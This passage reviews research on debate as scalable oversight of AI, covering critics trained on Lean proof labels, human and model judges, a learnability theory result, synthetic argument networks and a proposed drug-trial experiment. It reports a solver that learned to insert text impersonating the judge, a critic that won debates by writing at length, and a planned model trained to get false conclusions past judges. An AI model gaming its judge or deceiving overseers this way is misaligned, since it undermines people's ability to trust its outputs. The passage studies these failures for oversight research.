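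Better labels could make a critic more accurate, but the critic also has to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the true answers, and these critics learned to classify solutions fairly well. Critics rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the critiques may have changed them too rarely.

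In their main experiment, which trained without true answers, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without a critic. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell after the peak. With debate, accuracy held up much longer. Some of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. The critic needed a word limit because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length.

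In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on empirical claims. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A single advocate made no significant difference. On related questions the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

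Model judges gave mixed results. In a version without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the critics in this study had trained on formal labels.

A judge's mistakes may also do more harm in debate than in ordinary training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that see the judge's verdicts but never the right answers. For any constant d above 1, they construct problems that the debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes is at least proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, the error rate can approach the share of wrong labels. This is a worst-case result, but it suggests that a critic's remaining errors could matter more if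 the critic judged a debate.

### Oversight experiments with artificial arguments

These experiments all use questions that people or current programs can answer. Synthetic scalable oversight is a proposal to study larger problems by replacing real arguments with artificial networks. Each point in a network stands for a claim, and the links show how claims support or contradict one another. Researchers generate the network, so they know which claims are true no matter how large the network is. They can train tiny models inside it and see which reward rules favor the truth.

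The developers have tried this only on a simplified model of mathematical research, in which agents work together to prove target theorems. The trained models had fewer than 10,000 parameters in total. A search over about 4,000 reward rules found one that worked better than the developers' own. The experiment measured how efficiently the agents proved theorems, not whether they were honest. The developers have also proposed networks for debate, but they have not yet tested their mathematical agents with real language models.

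The results will be useful only if the networks resemble real arguments. Data from Lean's library can help set their structure, but the library leaves out useless theorems and most alternative proofs. It also contains no attempts to mislead.

### Will critics improve as provers do?

Some researchers expect skill in checkable subjects to carry over to less formal questions. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Jacob Pfau writes that experience with current models gives a strong reason to expect usable generalization. He sees the practical issue as how many resources it would take to make that generalization more reliable through debate. Better provers would also help train critics, since they could produce and check harder proofs.

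Some evidence suggests that judges improve with general ability. In the debates in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But Elasky and colleagues note that, across the oversight games in that study, oversight became less likely to succeed as the overseen system grew stronger.

Other researchers think that mathematics is too unlike the tasks that matter. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues point out that many tasks have several good outcomes, whose quality depends on context, preferences or long-term effects. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones when no answer is objectively right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gives a similar warning about political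 and ethical questions. Barnes and Christiano add that people and models know some things by reasoning step by step and others by generalizing from many examples. A critic of proofs practices only step-by-step reasoning.

Much of this disagreement depends on which errors are common in ordinary work. Drawing a conclusion that the data do not support is similar to making a bad step in a proof, but a critic trained on proofs has had no examples of errors like failing to mention that half the patients dropped out.

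### An experiment that could decide

A good test needs arguments that are not proofs but whose errors researchers know for certain. Researchers could get these by simulating data, such as a drug trial in which the drug does nothing but healthier patients are more likely to receive it. Models would analyze the data and write reports recommending for or against the drug. Half the reports would come from a model trying to be accurate, and half from one trained to get false conclusions past a judge.

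The researchers would train three copies of one model as critics, using the same English proofs. One copy would get Lean's labels, another a strong model's labels, and the last Lean's labels in random order, as a control for learning the format. Non-experts would then judge the reports and a set of new proofs, each with help from one critic. The main measure would be

$$T = \frac{\text{gain in the judges' accuracy on reports}}{\text{gain in the judges' accuracy on proofs}}$$

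where each gain is the Lean-trained critic's advantage over the control. The researchers would repeat the experiment with larger models and harder proofs. If critics improve as provers do, T should be clearly above zero and should not shrink as the models grow. If mathematics is too different, T should stay near zero even when the critic becomes excellent at proofs. The critic with a strong model's labels would show whether Lean's verdicts add anything to the transfer.

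The researchers should report results separately for bad inferences and missing facts, and for honest and deceptive reports, because a critic might help with honest mistakes but fail against a model trained to deceive. The researchers would need about 1,250 independent judgments per critic for each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%. The design can't test moral claims, because researchers have no way to build the right answer into a simulation.
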